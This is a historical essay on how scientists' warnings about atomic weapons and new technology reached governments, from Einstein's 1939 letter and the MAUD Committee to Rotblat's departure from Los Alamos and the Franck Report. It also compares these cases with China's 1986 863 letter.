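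The belief gets the motive right, though not the words. Szilard later wrote that he and his colleagues had wanted to produce the bomb because they feared Germany would get ahead, and that only having bombs ready could stop Germany from using its own. A President who saw a request for "quick action" in the first paragraph, then read about such bombs and about Germany, could infer that the scientists wanted to produce one.

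Einstein discussed Germany at the end of his letter. The one fact he offered was that Germany had stopped selling Czechoslovak uranium. He explained this by noting that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the German foreign ministry, belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American work. His explanation was a guess based on a family connection, though a reasonable one in 1939.

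Szilard added a four-page memorandum to Einstein's two-page letter. The memorandum began by discussing power stations, medicine and radioactive fuel for ships and aircraft. Oettinger's *Atomic Letters* reproduces the Roosevelt Library's copies of two of the Columbia group's physics papers alongside the letter. Roosevelt could read only the letter, and anyone he asked for a technical opinion could look at the experiments.

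### Delivery and reply

Sachs had all this in the middle of August and kept it for eight weeks. He wanted a long appointment so that he could read the material aloud, because he thought public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink". Then the war began, and Roosevelt had no time for him. By the end of September, Szilard, Wigner and Teller had decided to give Sachs another two weeks before trying someone else. Roosevelt had not yet received the letter, though OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, blames him for taking two months to see Sachs after receiving it.

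Sachs got his appointment with Roosevelt on 11 October and read out his own summary instead of Einstein's letter. He described nuclear power and medicine before bombs. According to OSTI, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the cost, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. The museum describes only one meeting, at which Roosevelt told Sachs, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." Sachs agreed, and Roosevelt told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that this required action. The dialogue comes from Sachs, who had reason to remember his own part as decisive.

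Roosevelt replied on 19 October, 78 days after the date on Einstein's letter but only eight after Sachs delivered it. *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939) announced a board to "thoroughly investigate" Einstein's suggestion about uranium, with Sachs's help. Its members were Briggs, who headed the Bureau of Standards, and representatives of the Army and the Navy, all officials with other jobs. Einstein had asked instead for one trusted person who could go from department to department, and Szilard had told Sachs that it should be a man of courage and imagination with some authority to act.

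Even so, his attention helped Szilard. On 16 October Szilard met executives of the Union Carbon and Carbide Company, who had been expecting Fermi, and asked them to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. The research director refused, saying that he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money. The company later offered to sell Szilard the graphite. On 21 October an Army officer on Briggs's committee asked how much money the physicists needed. Szilard asked for about $2,000 to buy the same graphite and was promised the money.

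Szilard was no better known on Saturday than on Monday, but the officers were there on Saturday because the President had sent for them after hearing from Sachs and Einstein. The comparison isn't perfect, since Wigner and Teller also spoke on Saturday, and a government can take risks that a company cannot.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Frisch and Peierls had less standing in Britain than Szilard had in America. They were refugees from enemy countries, and officials had kept them out of secret work on radar. Mark Oliphant, the Australian who headed their physics department at Birmingham, was working on radar and knew Tizard. He sent Tizard their memorandum on 19 March 1940 and told him that he had gone over the idea with Frisch and Peierls and thought it should be taken seriously.

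Frisch and Peierls had written two documents. The technical one contained the calculation of the critical mass. The other explained in a few pages, without equations, what the bomb would do and what Britain should do about it. An official could read the second and give the first to a physicist to check.

Frisch and Peierls discussed strategy despite saying they were not competent to do so, as the American Nuclear Society remarks. They called the bomb practically irresistible. They also warned that wind would spread the radioactive material, so Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians. This, they wrote, might make it "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They considered setting it off under water near a naval base, but thought that this too would probably kill many civilians.

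Frisch and Peierls still asked for the bomb, as a counter-threat to a German one. They wrote that Britain should start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They were much franker than Einstein about what they wanted, and they gave deterrence as the purpose. The Generalist Academy's *The atom bomb memo* (2022) observes that they misjudged how willing the Allies would be to use it.

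Tizard doubted that anyone could make such a bomb in time for the war, but he passed the memorandum to George Thomson, who was already studying uranium for the government. Thomson's small committee of physicists, later called the MAUD Committee, met on 10 April and took the idea seriously enough to start checking it.

### The 863 letter

In March 1986, four Chinese scientists made a similar private appeal for a much broader programme. Three years earlier, President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, and in 1985 European governments had started Eureka, a joint technology research programme. Wang Daheng, an optical scientist, and Chen Fangyun, a specialist in radio electronics, thought China had to respond. Wang Ganchang, who had helped build China's atomic bomb, and Yang Jiachi, an expert on controlling satellites, also signed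 the appeal.

Their letter is an early warning only in a loose sense, because they were less afraid of what the new technologies would do than of China falling too far behind to catch up. They argued that other countries would not sell their best technology, and proposed that China follow the most important foreign work in a few fields, using scientists it already had.

The four scientists signed the letter on 3 March. According to Chinese accounts, Wang Daheng sent it through Zhang Hong, a colleague at the Academy of Sciences and the son-in-law of Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader. On 5 March Deng wrote on it that the matter needed a quick decision, and told the premier, Zhao Ziyang, to consult experts and officials. More than 200 experts spent the following months working out a plan. When an official asked the scientists how much money they needed, they are said to have suggested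 200 million yuan a year. That autumn the leadership approved 10 billion yuan over 15 years, more than three times that rate.

The 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter, covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Deng decided it should serve both civilian and military needs, but put civilian needs first.

| | Einstein letter, 1939 | Frisch–Peierls memorandum, 1940 | 863 letter, 1986 |
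|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Sachs, an adviser to the President | Oliphant, the authors' head of department | Zhang Hong, Deng's son-in-law |
| Addressee | Roosevelt | Tizard | Deng |
| Request | A contact person, uranium ore and help with private funds | Production of a bomb, as a counter-threat | Research to follow foreign technology in a few fields |
| Days to a first response | 78 from the letter's date, 8 from delivery | 22, to the committee's first meeting | 2 |
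| First money granted | $6,000 | A few thousand pounds in university contracts | 10 billion yuan over 15 years, about $2.7 billion |
| What was built | The atomic bomb, in the Manhattan Project | The same bomb, after Britain joined the American work | Supercomputers and experimental reactors, among much else |

The Chinese figure is the budget for a whole programme, while the other two cover first experiments, so the sums are not directly comparable.

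### The messenger and the reader

When a warning depends on a calculation, a sceptic who knows people able to check it may be more useful than a sympathetic President. Einstein's signature got three little-known refugee physicists a hearing from Roosevelt. The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* explains that they chose Einstein because he was world-famous and already knew the Roosevelts. But Roosevelt could not judge the physics, and none of the three officials he appointed was a nuclear physicist. Tizard had far less power and doubts about the bomb, but he knew who could check the claim.

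Expert readers can also fail to pursue a warning, as the Navy did after Gunn heard Fermi explain the physics in person. Wang Daheng and his colleagues wrote to Deng, who had the power to order a programme and already knew what scientists like Wang Ganchang had done for China. Most scientists won't have a reader like that, so they will have to find someone who can reach the top of government and name in their letter the experts who should examine the claim. Einstein named Fermi, Szilard and Joliot-Curie as the people doing the work, but he did not suggest who should judge it.

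Scientists should also give their messenger a deadline. Sachs held the letter for 57 of the 78 days between its date and Roosevelt's reply, partly because war broke out. Szilard had let Sachs decide when to deliver it, and had no alternative to him ready when Lindbergh failed to reply.

### The size of the request

An official can grant a small technical request without accepting the whole warning. For example, the Army officer could approve $2,000 for a test of graphite even if he doubted that atomic bombs were possible.

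But an official can also approve a small request and then forget about it. According to Smyth, Briggs did not report the transfer of the $6,000 until 20 February 1940. Szilard found it incredible that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Securing uranium ore was the first task on Einstein's list, but Sachs did not approach the Belgian mining company about it until June 1940. A warner who asks for a test should therefore also ask for a date by which the money will arrive, and say what the government should do if the test succeeds.

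The Chinese scientists' experience suggests that scientists who give warnings may ask for too little. They asked for a modest sum and got several times more, though from a leader who had already made science one of his priorities. Szilard was asking people who doubted him, and he might have lost the $2,000 if he had started by asking for $100,000.

### The rival and the purpose

Sachs spent the first part of his presentation on power and medicine, but Roosevelt summed it all up as stopping the Nazis from blowing America up. The German threat gave him a reason to act at once and a goal for the work, which was to have the weapon first. If he had heard only about power stations, he could have left uranium to industry.

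The 863 letter shows that a warning that names a rival does not have to lead to a weapon. The letter responded to an American military programme, yet China's leaders put most of their effort into civilian research. This was possible because lasers and computers have many uses. Einstein and Sachs also mentioned peaceful uses of uranium, but the only danger they described was a German bomb, and the obvious response was to build one too.

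### Conditions on use

Einstein wrote nothing about what the United States should do with a bomb. He did not say that it should serve only to deter Germany, or that the government should reconsider if Germany had none. The contact person he asked for would have passed on information and advice but had no power over decisions. In March 1940 he wrote again to report that German uranium research was expanding and to ask whether Szilard's paper should stay unpublished. In April he supported Sachs's suggestion that a nonprofit organisation with its own trustees should raise the money and run the work. That might have given scientists some control over what followed, but Einstein recommended it because it would be faster.

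In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt restricted discussion of general policy on the bomb to himself, the Vice-President, the Secretary of War, the Army's Chief of Staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The group included no one who had written or carried the letter.

Einstein had little reason in August 1939 to set rules for a weapon he thought might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Conditions might also have lost him the President's attention, and he could not have enforced them. Frisch and Peierls did write down their doubts about killing civilians, but only as advice that a government was free to ignore. In 1943 Britain obtained an American promise not to use the bomb against anyone without British consent. This was a real condition, but it gave the power to refuse to ministers rather than physicists, and the British government consented to the bombing of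 Japan in July 1945.

Still, Einstein could easily have added a sentence to the letter saying that the danger came from Germany and asking the President to hear the physicists again if that danger passed. The request would not have bound Roosevelt, but the scientists who wanted a hearing in 1945 could have asked him to keep to the terms on which they had first approached him, instead of having to find a new messenger and start again.

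## How an advisory committee stalls a warning or turns it into a programme

A government that cannot judge a warning for itself often hands it to an advisory committee. The United States did this with uranium in October 1939, and Britain did the same in April 1940. By July 1941 the British committee had concluded that an atomic bomb was practicable and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The American committee had started six months earlier but still did not expect a bomb any time soon. The United States built the bomb after a few people bypassed the American committee and took the British conclusion to the President.

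### The Uranium Committee

Briggs served on the Uranium Committee with Colonel Keith Adamson and Commander Gilbert Hoover, who came from the Army and Navy offices that developed weapons. Roosevelt asked the three men to look into the problem but set no deadline for their report. Six others attended their first meeting on 21 October 1939, including Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Teller. Smyth thinks Szilard's memorandum was more or less the basis of the discussion.

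On 1 November the three members sent Roosevelt a report with eight recommendations. They named both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities. Their most specific proposal was to buy 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, so that physicists could measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Other recommendations were either general or never carried out. The Army and Navy supplied $6,000. A year after the report, the physicists had spent about $3,200 of it, on graphite and cadmium.

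The committee did not meet again until 28 April 1940. By then physicists had shown that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and officials in Washington had heard that a large part of a Berlin research institute was working on uranium. The members seem to have agreed that the work should go faster, but they made no definite recommendation because the carbon measurements at Columbia were nearly finished.

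Up to this point Briggs had a good defence, because Szilard himself had told him that nobody need spend much until someone had measured the carbon. In the middle of May, Sachs told the White House that the result was favourable. On 15 June a group of physicists whom Briggs had called together recommended spending $40,000 on further measurements and about $100,000 on an experiment with a fifth to a quarter of the material that a chain reaction would need. Columbia got its first contract on 8 November, almost six months after Sachs's report. It was for $40,000, less than a third of the recommended total.

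Part of that delay came from a reorganisation. In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, to organise science for war, and put the Uranium Committee under it. Adamson and Hoover left. Six scientists joined Briggs: Pegram, Tuve, Gunn, Breit, the physicist Jesse Beams and the chemist Harold Urey, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering heavy hydrogen. The committee no longer lacked expertise, but it remained slow. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects totalling about $300,000, and several million dollars for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over the same period.

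According to *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014), the committee had concluded by early 1941 that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. Bush therefore suspected that uranium would produce power rather than a weapon, and he had other projects that could help in the war.

### Attempts to hurry the committee

The scientists who had given the warning tried several ways to speed up the committee, first by going back to Einstein. Despite its title, *Einstein's second letter to Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1940) was written to an intermediary, almost certainly Sachs, because it refers to "the letter which I addressed to the President" and to the October meeting that the recipient had arranged. Einstein dated the letter 7 March and again pointed to the German work. It probably helped to bring about the April meeting, where German research was one of the two new subjects.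 But it gave the committee only another reason to hurry, not the number it was waiting for.

Sachs kept writing to the White House through May, asking for more money and better organisation. The carbon result helped his case more than Einstein's second letter had, because it gave the committee the answer it had said it was waiting for.

Szilard wanted a group of scientists who knew the subject and could put their opinions on the official record. Urey chaired such a group in June 1940, according to *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), notes that Szilard prepared for a talk with Bush almost four years later. By Szilard's account, the group met only once. Officials dissolved it because Congress might one day ask why the government had spent money on the advice of men who had not long been American citizens. Wigner was so discouraged that he asked Briggs to release him from uranium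 work, and he stayed away for about six months.

This was apparently the 15 June meeting that Smyth describes. Szilard remembered the group asking for about half a million dollars, while Smyth quotes a memorandum from that August whose figures total about $140,000. The memorandum is the better evidence, though Szilard may have been counting the full-scale experiment that would have come next.

Secrecy then kept the remaining scientists from sharing information. Columbia's contract, signed in November 1940, barred Fermi and Szilard from learning about the Navy's work on separating uranium-235 with centrifuges. Urey, who was doing that work at Columbia, could no longer discuss it with them. Szilard also complained that for the next year Briggs withheld relevant information even from members of his own committee.

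Szilard thought that keeping scientists ignorant of each other's work had done great harm. He recalled Thomson remarking, on a visit to America, that the government might well keep the work secret from the men doing it, and asking whether it would keep any of it secret from the Germans. In 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn had made measurements that bore on the fission cross-section of uranium-235, but Szilard was too discouraged to write them up. Urey knew that separating the isotope might be possible, but not what they had measured. If either side had known both facts, Szilard wrote, they would certainly have done the simple calculation showing that a small bomb was possible. Frisch and Peierls had done it in Birmingham after one conversation.

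Szilard had a grievance and was writing with hindsight. He was also pressing Bush to support his own reactor design, and some of his technical forecasts in the same notes were too pessimistic. For example, he gave the gaseous diffusion plant no better than an even chance of success, though Ord calls the plant the workhorse of the American programme. Szilard's claim about the missed calculation is a guess about what clever people would have thought of. But he knew first-hand what officials had kept from him, and Oliphant soon found that other scientists had the same difficulty.

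### The MAUD Committee

Thomson, who chaired the British committee, started as a sceptic. His own team in London had failed to get a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, and by February 1940 he had decided the subject was not worth pursuing. The other original members were James Chadwick, Oliphant, John Cockcroft and Philip Moon, all physicists who could do the experiments themselves or give them to their own laboratories. The committee's name, MAUD, came from a telegram in which Bohr had mentioned "Maud Ray Kent", which the physicists took for a coded message. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they learned only in 1943 that Maud Ray was a governess who had taught Bohr's son English.

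Britain was as wary of refugees as the United States. Because Frisch and Peierls were enemy aliens, they could not sit on Thomson's committee, which was checking their memorandum. But in September 1940 the committee set up a technical sub-committee and let them join it. Three months earlier, American officials had dissolved Urey's group out of a similar wariness of refugees.

A bomb might have been impossible for several separate reasons, and the committee gave each of them to people who could test it.

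- The critical mass might be too large. Chadwick's group at Liverpool tried to measure the fission cross-section, but they had only ordinary uranium and the results were inconclusive. In 1941 Tuve's group in Washington used a speck of nearly pure uranium-235 and made measurements that Chadwick had asked for. The cross-section was smaller than Frisch and Peierls had assumed, but the committee still calculated a critical mass of only about 8 kg.
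- Nobody might be able to separate the uranium-235. Franz Simon's group at Oxford studied gaseous diffusion, in which light molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly faster than heavy ones.
- The bomb might blow itself apart too soon. Maurice Pryce calculated that between 1 and 10 per cent of the uranium would split first. Even 1 per cent would release as much energy as 180,000 times the bomb's weight in TNT.
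- The explosion might do little damage. George Kistiakowsky, an American chemist, argued that most of the energy would merely heat the air. Peierls, his assistant Klaus Fuchs and the Cambridge physicist Geoffrey Taylor worked out how the blast would travel and concluded that he was wrong.

Separation was the expensive part because each pass through a barrier enriched the uranium only slightly. The only suitable gas was uranium hexafluoride, whose molecules weigh 349 units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238. A gas passes through a barrier at a speed inversely proportional to the square root of its molecular weight, so one pass can raise the ratio of light to heavy molecules by a factor of at most √(352/349), or 1.0043. Ordinary uranium has about one part of uranium-235 to 140 of uranium-238. To reach 99 parts to one, the ratio must rise nearly 14,000-fold, which takes at least 2,200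 passes.

In December 1940 Simon designed a factory to make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. His group had experimented with copper gauze, using carbon dioxide and water vapour because the uranium gas was scarce and corrosive. The factory would need 70,000 square metres of barrier, 40 acres of land, 60,000 kilowatts of power and 1,200 workers. He thought it would take 12 to 18 months to build and cost about £4 million, which the committee raised to £5 million in its report. The estimate turned out to be far too low, but a minister could compare it with the price of other weapons and ask an engineer whether it was right.

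The committee spent little to get this far. The universities paid at first, and government contracts from September 1940 eventually came to about £12,000. An order for uranium hexafluoride added £5,000. Together the contracts and the order were worth about $68,000, less than a quarter of what the American government had approved by November 1941, though the ministry also paid some of the scientists' salaries. A lack of American funding therefore cannot explain why the British reached an answer first.

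Thomson circulated a draft on 26 June 1941, and the members edited it heavily. Much of the revised text covered practical matters. Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company, had estimated when the material would be ready. An ordnance expert thought the mechanism for firing the two halves of the bomb together would take one or two months to design and weigh no more than a ton, so a bomber could carry it. To illustrate the likely damage, the MAUD Committee cited an explosion of similar size in 1917, when a munitions ship blew up at Halifax in Canada and destroyed almost everything within about three quarters of a mile.

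The members recommended giving the bomb the highest priority and said that any considerable delay would postpone the bomb by the same amount. They said the government should begin planning a factory and training supervisors, but could hold back the really large sums until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the plant. In a second report, they advised that uranium power, where the Americans had been putting most of their effort, was not worth considering during the war.

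The committee also made a political judgement that went beyond its technical task. Its members argued that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon. This argument removed the obvious reason for stopping if Germany turned out to have no bomb.

### From the report to the Army

In the best-known account, Briggs locked the British report in his safe. Oliphant flew to the United States in late August 1941, officially to discuss radar, and asked why nobody had responded. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) repeats Oliphant's complaint that Briggs, "this inarticulate and unimpressive man", had not shown the British reports to his own committee.

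The story is true but incomplete, because Briggs was not the only American with a copy. Gosling records that Bush and his deputy James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard, received a draft in July from their own office in London. The M.A.U.D. Committee (1941) dated its report July, so Briggs can have had the draft in his safe for only six or seven weeks when Oliphant arrived, not the five months or so implied by the museum's date of March 1941. He did harm by keeping it from the scientists who could have acted on the physics, but most of the American delay had happened before the report existed.

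Oliphant then went to see Ernest Lawrence, head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, where Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had identified plutonium earlier that year. Lawrence was already impatient with the committee, and he had a standing with Bush that Szilard lacked. In Chicago that September, he discussed the bomb with Conant and Arthur Compton, and he and Compton urged Conant to order another review.

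Briggs deserves credit for the first of the three reviews in 1941, because he asked Bush that spring for an impartial assessment of the work. Bush turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which appointed a committee under Compton and asked it how important uranium was to the military and how much the government should spend. The committee reported on 17 May in favour of a stronger effort but did not discuss the design or manufacture of a bomb in any detail. Bush then added two industrial engineers and asked for a second report on the engineering. OSTI's *The MAUD Report* describes Bush as disappointed with this second report, which he received only days before the British draft of the MAUD report. In July the National Defense Research Committee approved $267,000 for uranium.

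For the third report, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) considered explosive fission in uranium-235 specifically. Its committee asked how likely a bomb was to work, how much it would destroy, how long it would take and what it would cost, and had answers by 6 November. The members wanted "some millions of dollars" available at once for trial separation units and for tests on separated uranium. They recommended putting a development engineer in charge of separation, giving selected scientists money to use as they thought best, and perhaps reorganising the whole programme.

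The Academy's report was only partly independent of the British one. Smyth counts them as independent evaluations because the Academy's committee never saw the British review, but its members cited a secret manuscript by Pryce and used his figures for the bomb's efficiency. They had also heard of Taylor's conclusion about the blast but had not seen his calculation, and they preferred a much lower estimate of the damage. The committee included Kistiakowsky, whose similar argument the British had rejected. Each group calculated the critical mass itself, so their agreement still carried some weight.

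Bush went to Roosevelt before the Academy reported. Thomson gave Conant the official British report on 3 October, and later that month Bush summarised the British views for Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace and explained how uncertain the predictions were. Roosevelt agreed to a larger effort, a new organisation, money from a special source and a full exchange of information with Britain. When the Academy's report arrived, it confirmed the course Roosevelt had already accepted. Bush told him in November that it was more conservative than the British report.

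Bush announced the reorganisation just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. The new leaders of the work, now called S-1, met on 18 December. Roosevelt had so far approved intensive research and development, but not the construction of factories. In June 1942 Bush and Conant sent him a plan for full production, with a bomb expected early in 1944. Roosevelt approved it by writing "OK" on the covering letter. A research agency could not build plants on that scale, so the Army took over construction, and Groves took command in September.

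### What the figures show

Ord writes that a badly run and poorly funded committee held up the American programme for three years, half the war. He estimates that the programme spent $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after, or 120 times as much.

His arithmetic is right, but dividing the funding at Groves's arrival makes it hard to see when it grew. Smyth puts the projects approved by November 1941 at about $300,000. If both men are roughly correct, nearly all of the $15 million dates from the last nine months before Groves arrived.

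| Period | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 1939 to November 1941 (25 months) | $0.3 million | $12,000 |
| December 1941 to August 1942 (9 months) | $14.7 million | $1.6 million |
| September 1942 to August 1945 (36 months) | $1.8 billion | $50 million |

These figures are approximate because Smyth counted approved projects, Ord counted spending, and the middle total is the difference between the two. But the conclusion would hold even if the figures were far off, since the monthly rate rose more than a hundredfold after the decisions of late 1941, then about thirtyfold when the Army took over. The stall lasted a little over two years rather than three.

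### Whether Einstein's first letter mattered

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that the letter of August 1939 was vital. It argues that Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee because of the letter, that the committee became S-1, and that S-1 led to the Manhattan Project.

Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter, since Roosevelt had already heard about fission and the government might have set up a similar committee anyway. He is also unsure that the committee was necessary, because it had failed to persuade the administrators that a bomb was worth building; the push to build one came from Britain. Einstein had no part in the later work. In 1941 Bush considered consulting him about diffusion but decided against it, partly because he thought Einstein politically unreliable.

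Wellerstein also explains why so many people believe the letter was important. After the war the government put a copy in many early copies of Smyth's report. If Einstein, the world's most famous scientist and a known pacifist, had thought the bomb necessary, it was harder for anyone else to object.

The spending figures support Wellerstein's view. If the letter had started the programme, spending should have risen soon afterwards, but it hardly rose for two years and then jumped within months of the British report. That report came from Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, which Einstein did not influence. Bush also received the report through an office that handled every kind of war research, so it would probably have reached him without a Uranium Committee.

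The museum could make a better case from the science than from the chain of committees. The $6,000 helped pay for the carbon measurement at Columbia, which led to Fermi's reactor and to plutonium. The enlarged committee also approved contracts with the Carnegie Institution, where Tuve worked, and with the University of Minnesota, where Alfred Nier had separated the uranium-235 that Tuve's group measured. The British used that measurement. Smyth does not explain what either contract was for, so their link to the measurement is only probable. If it is real, the British report that reached Washington relied partly on work that Einstein had helped start.

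The letter therefore started a study and may have brought the plutonium bomb forward, but it did not persuade the government to build anything. To judge the letter's effect better, historians would need to know whether Columbia would have found the money for graphite elsewhere, and whether Bush would have trusted the British conclusion without American measurements to compare it with.

### Why one committee worked

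The two committees worked in such different circumstances that comparing them is not a fair test of how to run one. Britain was at war from the start, and German aircraft were bombing its cities while the physicists worked, whereas the United States was neutral. The committees also started from different papers. Szilard had given Briggs a plan for a reactor, which might or might not lead to a bomb, while Frisch and Peierls had given Thomson a description of a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. Some of the American preoccupation with nuclear power therefore came from the scientists who had warned about a weapon.

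The wording of the question still seems to have made a large difference. A committee told to "look into the problem" cannot give a wrong answer and has no clear point at which to stop. Thomson's committee had no fixed date either, but it asked in effect whether a bomb could be ready for this war, and every part of the answer needed a number. The Academy's three reports are the best evidence that wording mattered, because the men who made the first one stayed on the committee while the question changed, though Compton was abroad for the second. The committee offered general encouragement when Bush asked about military importance, and estimates of size, cost and time when the question was about a bomb. New measurements and news of British optimism also helped, so the change of question was not the only cause. A vague question can be recognised from the first report if the recommendations do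 not specify a result that would trigger the next step. Briggs's committee, for example, had ordered the carbon test without agreeing what it would do if the test succeeded.

Officials can also get poor advice by asking a committee too narrow a question. In 1941 they asked a panel that included Fermi and Szilard whether spontaneous fission would make a uranium-235 bomb hard to set off. They did not ask it to consider the bomb as a whole, and Szilard never saw the text of the recommendation that went out in the panel's name. He called this the question-and-answer game, and he saw it again after the Army took over. Asked for a safe distance between two reactors, the scientists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answered ten miles. If someone had asked them to balance safety against time and materials, they would have given a much smaller figure. Experts who are asked questions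 one at a time and never see the conclusion should suspect that nobody is combining their answers.

The committee needed experts, but expertise was not enough. After June 1940 Briggs had able scientists around him, and the work still went slowly. The British members also controlled the experiments, so when someone raised a doubt at one meeting, they could test it by measurement before the next. They also spent much more time on the subject. Briggs was running a large government bureau, and the six months between his first two meetings were an early sign that he could not give uranium the time it needed. Szilard thought that a less able person who worked only on uranium could judge it better than an abler one who worked on it part-time, and he proposed a permanent board of experts to whom any scientist on the project could bring a doubt.

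The rule about who could read the papers did the most avoidable damage. Both governments had reasons to keep uranium research secret, and both distrusted refugees. But the British readmitted Frisch and Peierls within months, whereas Columbia's contract separated two groups at the university that each held half of the answer. Such secrecy is hard to detect from inside because people don't know what they are missing. A scientist who has given a warning can test for it by asking to see the committee's conclusions. Szilard could not see them, and neither could most members of Briggs's own committee when the British drafts arrived.

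Finally, somebody must be able to act on the answer. From March 1941, Lindemann, by then Churchill's scientific adviser, normally attended the British technical meetings or sent a representative, and a representative of Imperial Chemical Industries normally attended too. The government soon put a minister in charge of a new bomb project. Even so, Britain had too few workers and too little spare industrial capacity to build a bomb during the war, and its project fell behind the American one. The United States had the industry, but for two years it had no one who both understood the claim and could order the work. Bush, who controlled a research budget and could see the President, filled that gap in October 1941.

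A scientist who raises a warning can tell early on whether a committee has such a person from how long it takes to pay for something small, such as Szilard's graphite.

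## Keeping a say once the programme exists

When Bush briefed Roosevelt on the British report in October 1941, he mentioned that scientists in Britain also advised on how to use a bomb. Roosevelt did not adopt the practice. Ord writes that Bush then told the American scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. One of his aims was to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who had just helped to win support for the programme.

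Scientists tried to regain a say in 1945, over whether to drop the atomic bomb on Japan, and again in 1949, over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. They failed both times, although officials considered their views much more seriously in 1949.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He described his departure in an essay, *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), much of which a museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*. He had wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944, over dinner at James Chadwick's house, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Late that year Rotblat saw that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to go home.

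The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these scientists a minority with a social conscience. He thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide.

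When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there showed Chadwick a thick file portraying Rotblat as a Soviet spy. Security agents had invented conversations and given them dates, which made them easy for Rotblat to refute. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

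Colleagues who shared his motive therefore never heard his reason, so his resignation could not persuade any of them. The ban also weakens his account of why they stayed, because he had to rely on conversations from before he left and from long afterwards. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a similar explanation shortly before he died. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that Feynman told the BBC that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

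The government had never promised that the bomb was only for Germany. Byers quotes minutes from May 1943 in which the project's military committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because Japan was less likely than Germany to learn anything from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using it. They agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead".

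### The Franck Report

In early May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of top officials who were to recommend the proper wartime use of atomic weapons, according to OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his next Secretary of State. Four physicists advised the committee as a Scientific Panel: Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 1 June the committee accepted Byrnes's proposal that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Historians believe Truman made the decision with Byrnes later that day.

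On 2 June Compton briefed the staff of the Chicago laboratory, which, as Gosling recounts, set off a flurry of activity. Compton told senior staff about the new committee but, Byers thinks, not that it would advise immediate use. James Franck, a refugee from Germany with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired a group of seven that included Szilard and Seaborg. They finished their report on 11 June. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued as follows:

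1. The secret will not last. Scientists elsewhere know the basic physics, Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years, and nobody can corner the world's uranium.
2. A larger stock of bombs will not protect the United States, because an enemy with fewer could strike first, and American industry is crowded into a few cities.
3. Safety therefore depends on an international agreement. The only alternative is to scatter the cities and factories.
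4. If an agreement is possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that it needs. The United States should instead demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It could still use the bomb on Japan later if those nations and the American public approved.
5. If no agreement is possible, the arms race will start as soon as the world sees a bomb explode. The United States should then delay even a demonstration and use the time to increase its lead.

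The Franck Report predicted the arms race well. It said other countries could overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the first Soviet test came four years later. It was too cautious about the weapon's power, predicting a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years. By Ord's figures, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months after the report was already slightly more powerful than that.

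Franck and colleagues also replied to an argument that Szilard had probably brought them. At a meeting in May, Byrnes had told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent on the bomb. The group answered that the public accepted large stocks of poison gas that the Army did not use, and would understand that a weapon can be kept for an extreme emergency.

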